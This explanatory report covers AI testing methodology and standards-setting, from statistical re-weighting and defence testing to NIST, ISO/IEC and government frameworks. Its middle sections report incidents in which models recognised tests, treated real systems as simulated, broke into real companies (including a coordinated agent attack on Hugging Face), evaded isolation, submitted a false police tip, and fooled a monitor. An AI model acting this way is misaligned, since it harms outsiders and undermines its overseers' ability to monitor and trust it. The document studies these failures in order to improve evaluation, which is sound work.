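The error rate has tripled, although the program is the same. The tester can predict this without taking any new photographs, by multiplying the error rate in each condition, $e_c$, by that condition's share in use, $w_c$, and adding up the results:

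$$E_{\text{use}} = \sum_c w_c\, e_c$$

This re-weighting is valid if the tester knows the shares and the error rate within each condition is the same in the test as in use. If the test photographs show light mist and the camera will face thick sea fog, 20 per cent is the wrong error rate to use. Dividing fog into bands of visibility would help, as long as each band contains enough photographs.

Re-weighting also magnifies the uncertainty in conditions that were rare in the test. If only 100 of 1,000 photographs are foggy, 20 errors among them are compatible with a true error rate of about 13 to 29 per cent. The corrected figure of 8.6 per cent therefore has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. If the tester had known the conditions of use and made 400 of the photographs foggy, the margin would have been about half as large.

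Weighting the test results cannot make up for a condition that the test never included. Suppose 5 per cent of the photographs in use show wildfire smoke, and the error rate on the rest is 8.6 per cent. The program might get every smoky photograph right or every one wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8.2 to 13.2 per cent. That range is still useful. If half of the photographs showed smoke, the range would be 4.3 to 54.3 per cent, and the tester would have to collect smoky photographs.

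For an attacker, who can wait for fog, the rate that matters is 20 per cent, however rare fog is.

Correcting test results is harder with agents, because their actions change what happens next. A program that labels a foggy photograph doesn't change the photograph, but an agent that replies curtly may make a customer angry. If the simulated customers never get angry, the test contains no angry conversations to re-weight.

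### How defence testing moves towards the field

Military testers have long worked with several levels of fidelity, because field trials are expensive and cannot cover everything. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis et al., 2024) describes three phases of testing in the United States. The contractor tests its own product, developmental testing checks the system while engineers can still change it, and operational testing tries it in conditions close to those of a mission. Different organisations with different aims run the phases, so the results are hard to combine. The contractor may also keep its data private. The Department of Defense may hold mission data too sensitive to share, so a company can spend years improving a system on images unlike those from real missions.

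Seif and colleagues illustrate several levels of fidelity with a program that finds people and vehicles in drone video. They tested it for people on the original video and two blurred versions, and for vehicles on video from a drone with a low-resolution camera and a better one with wider views. They also compared video-game scenes with footage of real fighting. A map of the program's mistakes on the video showed that most were near the edges of the picture. The government's testers could not have seen this from an overall score. The contractor could share such a map without handing over its data.

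They define fidelity as how accurately a model captures a system and its surroundings, and treat the blurred videos as lower fidelity. But whether blurring lowers fidelity depends on how the program will be used. If the drone's camera shakes in the wind, a blurred video may be closer than a sharp one to the footage the program will receive.

The paper recommends five actions:

- share summaries of test data from throughout development;
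- record the fidelity of each model and the conditions of each test;
- work out how the models and tests relate to one another;
- combine tests made with and without access to the system's inner workings;
- develop methods for merging all of this evidence.

The third and fifth are the difficult ones, and Seif and colleagues say that existing methods still need adapting to AI. A simple statistical technique shows what such a method could do. Let $\bar F$ be the average share of vehicles missed in a few field scenes, $\bar S_{\text{same}}$ the average in simulated copies of those scenes, and $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ the average over a much larger set of simulated scenes. The combined estimate is

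$$\hat m = \bar F + \big(\bar S_{\text{all}} - \bar S_{\text{same}}\big)$$

Say the program misses 12 per cent of vehicles in 50 field scenes, 7 per cent in simulated copies of those scenes and 10 per cent across 5,000 simulated scenes. The field scenes were easier than average, so the estimate rises from 12 to 15 per cent. The simulator understates the miss rate, but this causes little error because the formula uses only the difference between the two simulated figures.

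A simulator is most useful when the program does badly in the same scenes in simulation and in the field. If the simulated and field results have a correlation of 0.9, and the tester scales the correction in the best way, the 50 field scenes give as precise an estimate as about 250 would without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.3, they give only the precision of about 55. A simulator with excellent graphics could easily have the lower correlation, so buyers should ask for this number. They should also ask whether the 5,000 simulated scenes resemble the missions, since the formula can't correct for a mismatch.

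The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous testing instead of a series of separate events. Testers would join at the start of development and keep checking the system after the military fields it. Simulation would complement live trials, with a record of the tests needed to show that each simulation is sound. The guidebook notes that developers change these systems quickly, so the results of a field trial may not apply to a version delivered two months later. Its first release left the testing of generative AI, and a fuller treatment of systems that learn by trial and error, to later editions.

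### ARIA: adding attackers and ordinary users

NIST takes a similar approach to civilian software in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme it launched in 2024. ARIA examines an application at three levels. Model testing uses set prompts to check whether the application does what its makers claim, red-teaming comes next, and field testing with ordinary users comes last.

One task in ARIA's pilot was to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Set prompts can test whether a chatbot recognises a spoiler, and red-teamers can try to trick it into revealing one. Ordinary users may get one by accident, perhaps by asking whether an actor will be back next season. Because the rule is the same in all three kinds of test, a difference in results shows what the less realistic test missed.

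Comparing test results with field results requires care with units. Suppose a chatbot reveals a spoiler in 1 of 100 set prompts and 8 of 100 field conversations. If a conversation averages eight messages, the two results agree. If it averages two, ordinary users are triggering spoilers in ways that the set prompts miss.

Field tests have limits too. Volunteers know they are in a study and may be more patient than paying customers. By the $3/n$ rule, field tests are also too small to rule out rare failures.

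### Models that recognise a test

Language models, unlike photograph classifiers, can sometimes detect from the text they receive that they are being tested. A 2025 study by the research training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and the evaluation company Apollo Research, described in The Decoder, measured how well models distinguish tests from real tasks. On tasks where the models acted as agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored nearly as high. The study recommended reporting this ability as a separate measure. In one 2026 evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and also worked to get around it.

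A model's ability to recognise tests can make measured harm rates too low or too high, because the share of runs in which it suspects a test differs between testing and use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 60 per cent of test runs but only 5 per cent of real ones. If it behaves perfectly when suspicious and does harm in 10 per cent of the other runs, it does harm in 4 per cent of all test runs and 9.5 per cent of all real ones. Another model with the same rates of suspicion might do harm only when it suspects a test, in half of those runs. It would then do harm in 30 per cent of all test runs and 2.5 per cent of all real ones.

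#### Mistaking the real world for a test

Re-weighting by suspicion would solve this if suspicion, like fog, were independent of the model's actions, but the incidents behind Anthropic's September assessment suggest that it isn't. In four security exercises, all built by the same outside partner, Anthropic told its models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models got into outsiders' systems.

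Anthropic first said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It later decided that this explanation had relied too much on the models' statements. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with stronger evidence that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

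The way researchers ask also affects the answer. Separate copies of Mythos 5, each shown one piece of evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to call it real than the model had been during the incident. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see the reply. So counting how often a model says "this is a test" is a poor measure of how often it recognises one.

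Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. The researchers reran the moment of discovery with different information added.

| Added information | Runs with any action against the company | Runs with more than reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
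| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note in the instructions prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Signs that an action was permitted affected this model's behaviour much more than signs that the environment was real. An environment with a convincing company history but no notices about access would look realistic but give the wrong failure rate. The experiment shows a good way to find out which features a test has to match, although those features may differ for other models.

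#### What the simulated reruns can show

Anthropic then built simulated exercises with similar traps and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, the rates were 82 per cent for Mythos 5, 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors.

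These models were right, because the environment was a simulation. The program that ran the exercises was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, and a language model had written the messages from supposed humans. The ranking of Mythos 5 as the worst is believable because it fits what the model did on the real internet. The 31 and 33 per cent figures are much harder to translate into a rate for real use, and Anthropic is unsure how realistic the exercise was.

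### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

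Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had unsolvable tasks. The benchmark's designers had included these by accident, because it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable. The agents also believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Their belief in this check seems to have led hundreds of agents to break into a real company's systems, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

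The impossible tasks in ExploitGym were unrealistic. A security worker who finds that a flaw can't be exploited would report this and move on. An agent given an impossible task had no honest way to pass, and this difference from real work strongly affected behaviour. A standard could require tests to include a scored option to report that a task is impossible, and some tasks where that is the right answer.

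METR's figures are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent records, which was far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions.

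Anthropic later tried a simplified version of the case on its own models. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38 per cent of runs. The result supports the idea that faulty training tasks raise the risk. It is weaker evidence that the production models are safe, because the simulation didn't recreate hundreds of agents working together for days.

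### Unintended actions on real websites

OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but other testers deliberately gave theirs access to the live internet because a replica can't reproduce its variety. The UK AI Security Institute used to do this by default in its security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute has since ended the practice.

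The tests don't have to involve security. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw on a server, or worked around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

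In one case, the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

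Randomly chosen web pages make for a very realistic environment because they include things that the designer of a replica would not think to add, such as a murder tip line. Nobody had foreseen the tip line, so nobody had forbidden the model from using it. A list of prohibited actions, like a list of failure modes, leaves out whatever nobody anticipated, and on a live website the actions it misses can affect strangers.

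### Combining realism with containment

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That condition is sensible, but the monitor must not rely on the model's claims about what is real. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Without the model's reasoning, it flagged about half.

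After closing the connection, someone has to check that it is closed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It says other layers were needed, including explicit limits in the instructions, a procedure for verifying that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene immediately.

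Testers can often keep much of the realism by making the information real and the actions harmless. The table shows how the shop could do this in four stages.

| Set-up | What it matches | What it misses | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers and payments | The rules and the tools | Requests nobody thought of | None, if the isolation holds |
| Past emails, simulated payments | Customers' real wording | Customers' reactions | Leaks of personal data |
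| Today's emails, with a clerk sending the replies and payments | Current problems and their mix | Reactions to the agent's own replies | Leaks of personal data |
| Live use with a low payment limit | Nearly everything | Large payments and rare failures | Wrong refunds up to the limit |

At each stage, the shop should compare the agent's failure rate with the rate from the previous stage. If the agent makes mistakes in 2 per cent of simulated conversations and 6 per cent of those based on past emails, the simulated customers are too easy, and the shop can improve them before relying on them again. It should also give the agent the same instructions and permission notices at every stage, because if a limit appears only in the simulation, the results may not show what the agent will do without it.

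A test of hacking skills can't end with a trial on real systems, because even a small attack on a real company does harm. Testers have to use replicas and accept a wider margin of error. They can narrow that margin by checking whether the model suspected it was being tested, reporting those runs separately, and including exercises where the right response is to stop.

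## How a common standard gets written, and what blocks agreement

Even if the shop tested its customer-service agent carefully at every stage, from simulation to live use, a laboratory could still reject the results because the two had never agreed on a method. Companies and governments usually settle such questions through standards bodies. The two most important for AI testing are ISO and the IEC, which write international standards and share a committee on AI called SC 42. Countries vote on the committee's standards, though many of the experts who draft them work for companies.

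### From proposal to certificate

A standard begins as a proposal. If enough countries support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, the countries comment, and the group revises it. Then the countries vote. Under the rules of ISO and the IEC, a full international standard needs two-thirds of the votes of the committee's full members, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 full members vote, eight can block it. A technical specification, which the two bodies use for subjects that are still changing, needs only the two-thirds majority, so blocking it takes 11 of the 30.

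Once a contract or a law makes the standard binding, someone has to check that a product or organisation complies. This check is called conformity assessment. A supplier can assess its own product, or an independent body can assess it and issue a certificate. Either way, the assessor can check only the requirements, which the standard's writers mark with the word "shall". Sentences with "should" are advice, so a product can comply without following them.

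### NIST's zero draft

In March 2025, NIST launched a pilot project to speed up the early stages of writing AI standards. According to Dunietz in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, people with a stake in these standards kept asking the agency for standards on some subjects as soon as possible and for a much wider range of experts to help write them. These requests conflict because consulting more people takes longer. NIST therefore does much of the consulting before the formal process starts. It publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a full "zero draft", revises it, and offers it to a standards body as a proposal.

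Testing is one of the pilot's two subjects. NIST released a 17-page outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, in July 2025. The first three clauses cover scope, references and definitions, as in other ISO standards. Clause 4 explains how the main concepts relate and what limits AI testing. Clause 5 covers what an organisation needs before it starts, such as clear objectives, a budget and independent assessors.

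NIST uses "evaluation" as the general term for finding out how far a system meets documented criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one method of evaluation, and it must follow a strict, repeatable procedure. Running the shop's agent on 300 fixed refund requests is therefore a test. Interviewing customers about the agent is an evaluation but not a test, and so, arguably, is a red-team exercise in which people try whatever occurs to them. NIST notes that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with one another and with how other fields use the term.

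The outline is strongest on reporting. It would require evaluators to report what they could and couldn't measure, how uncertain their results are, how far those results generalise, and why they made their main choices. NIST also warns against presenting a test of a model alone as a measure of the whole system's security.

Methods appear only in two appendices. One will contain worked examples. The other will be a deliberately incomplete catalogue, listing the inputs each method needs and weaknesses such as contamination. NIST says the field is changing too fast for technical detail. Clause 5 names broad concerns such as security, privacy and misuse, but the outline has no list of failure modes, no required attack, no dataset and no pass mark.

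An assessor certifying the shop against such a standard could check that it had written down its objectives, chosen a suitable method and reported the uncertainty. The shop could get its certificate even if its agent wrongly refunded one in 20 excluded orders, as long as the shop had documented that figure.

#### The comments

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, asked NIST to make adversarial testing a foundation of the standard instead of an optional appendix. Its seven other requests included a common severity scale, more coverage of agents, checks on where models come from, monitoring after release, and "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together so that someone fixes what the attackers find. It also asked NIST to separate the evaluator's intent from the threat model, so that readers can tell an attempt to break a system from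 a check that it works.

The Chamber is right about adversarial testing. NIST (2026) itself reported in a March presentation that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. A standard can require testers to search for weaknesses without prescribing which attacks they use. It could require them to describe the attacker they imitated, count every attempt, and report how often the same team finds a deliberately planted weakness.

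Another industry group, TechNet (2025), said a standardised approach was urgently needed but wanted practitioners to have flexibility as systems change. Hugging Face (2025) objected that evaluation is wider than TEVV and includes benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world effects. Part of that disagreement is about terminology, since NIST's outline already allows for benchmarking and user interviews.

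#### Where the draft stands

NIST stopped taking comments on the outline on 12 September 2025. In May 2026, it reorganised its AI consortium, which had brought together more than 280 organisations, and gave the testing draft to one of the consortium's six task groups. The pilot's other draft, on documentation, came out in July, and ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the pilot's first. On 30 July, the project's page still offered only the outline for testing, and no full text seems to have appeared by early December, more than 16 months after the outline.

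When NIST finishes the text, it will go to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If that committee proposes it and SC 42 accepts, the ordinary process begins, and NIST will have no more influence than any other contributor. The countries in SC 42 could then make adversarial testing central again, or remove the little that the draft requires.

Meanwhile, NIST has kept publishing guidance, which doesn't require a vote. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from a set of events and tools. It should help an organisation judge whether an AI system suits its own purposes, but two organisations could follow it and get results that can't be compared.

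A November draft from NIST (2026) may do more for a common standard, because it could supply the shared list of attacks that the testing outline lacks. The draft revises NIST's taxonomy of attacks to focus on agents, and NIST intends it to inform other standards. It still covers only attacks, so it doesn't help with accidents or reward hacking.

That draft and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released the same month, both use "SI" (super intelligence) where NIST used to write "AI". The change is awkward because NIST is also drafting a terminology standard and has promised to match ISO's definitions.

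### What other bodies have finished

ISO and the IEC have been writing about AI testing since at least 2020, when they added a report on it to their software-testing series. Such reports contain no requirements, but a separate series, numbered 42119, now goes further.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TR 29119-11 | Introduction to AI and how to test it | Published by ISO/IEC (2020) |
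| TS 42119-2 | How to apply the software-testing standards to AI | Published by ISO/IEC (2025) |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Final draft from ISO/IEC (2026) |
| TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | ISO/IEC registered the project in April 2025 |
| TS 42119-8 | Quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts with text | ISO/IEC working group has a draft |

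Part 2 contains requirements as well as guidance. Testers start by identifying the risks of a system and its development, then choose test techniques to match. But the document includes no shared set of test cases, and two laboratories that identify different risks will run different tests. Part 7, as first scoped, offers only guidance, so a company couldn't fail it. Part 8 could make results more comparable, since it is to include requirements, red-teaming and ways of interpreting results, but it covers only text, which leaves out the payments that the shop's agent makes.

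In the European Union, if a high-risk AI system complies with a harmonised standard, regulators presume that it meets the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requested and then formally recognised. The Act gives no numbers, so the standards have to supply the measures. In 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects by April 2025, including data quality, robustness and conformity assessment. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

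A separate EU code of practice covers general-purpose models. It requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result is sound under the test conditions) and external validity (it also holds outside them). The code names some broad risks, such as help with cyberattacks, but doesn't supply a shared dataset for testing them.

#### The international network's guidance

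*Best Practice* (2026) is the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, which used to call itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. It wrote the document for independent evaluators who run existing benchmarks with automatic scoring, and released it in July, 20 months after the network was founded.

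Under the guidance, evaluators should define what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, check automatic judges against human labels, and keep full records of each run. They should always score outputs by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts to find each model's best performance. The network also warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

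Evaluators should also adjust prompts and settings on one part of a benchmark and report results on another. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result, though it says the absolute number of items is what matters. Splitting the benchmark keeps tuning from inflating the reported score, but it also makes the score less precise. For a model that gets about 80 per cent right on a 500-item benchmark, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way if all the items are used and 7 points if only a quarter are.

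The guidance leaves out most of what a standard for failures needs. It covers how well models perform tasks and excludes red-teaming, agents, the construction of new tests, the interpretation of results, and "propensity", or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. So the shop gets a good way to measure whether a model understands refund rules, but no way to measure whether the agent will evade them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network will turn to agents next.

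### The US tests of hacking ability

Governments can also arrange tests without a standards body. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials finished the framework by the deadline, about two months later, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers would submit models for testing before release.

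That is very fast by the standards of SC 42, but almost nobody outside the arrangement knows what the tests are. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not disclose the framework, its metrics or a start date. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the disclosure as "very partly" revealing. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

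Test designers have good reasons to hide the hacking tasks, but those reasons hardly apply to the scoring rule, the number of attempts or the amount of computing power a model may use. Without those details, other laboratories can't repeat a result and buyers can't tell what a pass means. The tests also measure whether a model can hack, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did so without anyone asking them to. A high score would show that such an attack is possible, but not how likely it is.

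### What blocks agreement

Secrecy is a problem well outside the White House too. NIST's CAISI gets private benchmarks through agreements with organisations such as METR, Scale AI and RAND, and testers without an agreement can't see them. Canada's AI safety institute has proposed a compromise in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* Evaluators would publish enough about a test's purpose and method for others to understand and trust the result, but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks. AITE and AILuminate already show that a host can keep items secret and still publish scores. A standard could also require hosts of hidden sets to disclose at least the number of items, the conditions they cover, and the error rates of the answer key and the judge.

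Companies have a more direct reason to disagree, because each gains from a test that its own product already passes. A standard flexible enough to let every supplier pick its own test would leave buyers no better able to compare products than they are now, even if the industry groups calling for flexibility are sincere. The best hope for agreement is that companies also buy AI. The shop's supplier builds its agent on another firm's model and needs to compare models just as the shop needs to compare agents. NIST's process also lets people comment by email, which costs a small company or a university far less than sending staff to committee meetings for years.

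Rivalry between states is harder to overcome. One stated aim of a NIST laboratory is to "position the U.S. to dominate in the AI technical standards arena". The US government's AI plan directs the agency to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. China isn't a member of the international network. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) points out that governments can use technical standards as trade barriers, for instance by requiring a test that only domestic firms can easily pass.

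Even so, the United States and China both take part in SC 42, which met in Singapore in April 2026 with more than 250 experts from over 35 countries. The two countries don't need to agree on politics to agree on how to count successful attacks or measure how many vehicles a program misses in snow. They are much less likely to agree on whether a chatbot's account of Taiwan is biased. Separating the measurement method from the pass mark would help, since each country could then set its own pass mark.

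Different industries also need different tests. A customer gets annoyed if the shop's agent wrongly refuses a request, but a patient may die if a hospital program wrongly tells them to stay at home. NIST plans a standard that applies to every sector, and the Chamber asked it for sector-specific examples. The usual solution is a common core with a supplement for each sector. In the medical supplement, hospitals choose the test cases and set the pass marks. The core could be too general to be useful. One way to check is whether two laboratories that follow it would report about the same failure rate for the same system.

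Testers might get different results even with identical instructions, because they have different access to models. CAISI's agreements with developers give it access before and after release and waive the terms of service so that it can try jailbreaks. A university usually gets the public version and may break those terms if it does the same. The network adds that companies serving the same model can run it at lower numerical precision or with a shorter context window, which changes what it can do. A standard can't force a developer to give testers more access, but it can require testers to record the version, the provider, the safeguards in place and whether they could see the model's reasoning. Readers would then know when two results came from different versions or test conditions.

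Cost limits access too. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for Part 2 alone. France's evaluation institute advises testers with little money to first identify the decision a result will inform, and to start with light tests that show whether a bigger one is worthwhile. Light tests are a sensible way to find obvious failures, but they can't rule out rare ones.

#### Languages and cultures

The network notes that people use AI across many languages but gives no procedure for testing in more than one. AILuminate covers English and French. Translating the items is not enough, because the judge may also do worse in another language. Nguyen and colleagues found that one scoring method counted 96 per cent of cases as successful attacks when the requests were in languages rare in training data, although many replies only translated the request back.

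In an invented example, the shop's agent gives a bad reply 5 per cent of the time in both English and Swahili. In English, the judge catches 95 per cent of bad replies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones, so it reports a failure rate of about 6.7 per cent. In Swahili, it catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 10 per cent, so it reports 13.5 per cent, about twice the English figure, although the agent fails equally often in both languages.

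A standard should therefore require human labels and a separate error rate for the judge in each language. Because an insult in one country may be a joke in another, people who live in each country also have to write some of the cases and decide what counts as a failure. The definitions of common failures, such as revealing someone's bank details, can stay the same everywhere.

#### Drafting that is slower than model releases

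OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation within five months. A committee that had chosen it as a required benchmark at the start of that period would still have been discussing the first draft of its standard by the end. Even the last steps take months. Countries had from 9 June to 4 August 2025 to vote on the final draft of ISO/IEC's Part 2, and ISO/IEC published it in November.

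A committee can keep a standard current by putting the parts that age quickly outside the main text. The standard would require testers to use the current edition of a named list of attacks, which its maintainers could revise every few months without another vote. But whoever controls the list gains much of the power that voting was supposed to distribute.

### Standardise now or wait

People who want to delay a standard argue that it would lock in immature methods. Their best evidence is that benchmarks the field trusted turned out to be faulty. If a procurement rule had required SWE-bench Verified in 2024, suppliers would have spent two years competing on a faulty test, and officials might still be using it. Some basic questions also remain open. For example, the network has no established way to measure whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so.

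But developers keep testing while they wait for a standard. Each sets its own test, and the resulting habits can be as hard to change as a standard. Researchers still used AdvBench in 2026, despite its many near-duplicate requests. A rule for counting attempts needed no advance in AI, and it would have exposed comparisons in which one attack got hundreds more chances than another.

The two sides are mostly right about different parts of a standard. The arithmetic of sampling doesn't change when a new model comes out. A standard can already require testers to report every attempt, the judge's errors, the version tested and the conditions left out, and to search for weaknesses under a stated threat model. Particular attacks, datasets and pass marks go out of date quickly, so each should have an expiry date. ISO's technical specifications suit this arrangement because they are provisional and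 are reviewed after three years.

By this measure, NIST's outline rightly keeps particular methods out of the main text, but leaving out adversarial testing altogether is too cautious. Reporting rules would let the buyer see how easy a supplier's test was, though the supplier could still choose an easy one.

### How to tell whether a standard works

Lane's report, written for NIST in January 2026 but not necessarily representing the agency's views, finds that no shared method exists for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. It outlines one in which evaluators would trace a chain from the money and expertise that go into a standard, through its publication and use, to goals such as fewer harmful failures. They would also take measurements before the standard came out and compare organisations it affected with similar ones it did not.

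The comparison matters because AI systems change anyway. In a made-up case, shops that adopt a testing standard see wrong refunds fall from 3.0 to 1.8 per cent of requests. Over the same period, the rate at other shops falls from 3.2 to 2.4 per cent because everyone gets better models. The estimated effect of the standard is

$$(1.8-3.0)-(2.4-3.2) = -0.4$$

percentage points, a third of the improvement that the adopters might advertise. Even that figure could be too generous if careful shops adopt first and would have improved faster without the standard.

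Lane notes that adoption may be low because companies haven't heard of a standard or because it doesn't suit its purpose, and that publicity can fix only the first problem. Studies that separate these causes cost money, and randomised trials cost the most. Lane cites a US task force that proposed spending $5 million a year to evaluate a six-year, $2.6 billion research programme, which is a little over 1 per cent of the programme's budget.

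It is much easier to measure whether a testing standard makes laboratories agree more. NIST could give 20 laboratories the same agent, with failures planted at a known rate, and have a random half of them use the draft standard. If the laboratories without the draft reported failure rates from 2 to 15 per cent and those with it reported rates from 5 to 8 per cent, the draft would be making results more consistent. Comparing the results with the planted rate would show whether they were also more accurate. NIST could run this trial before SC 42 votes, while the text is still easy to change.
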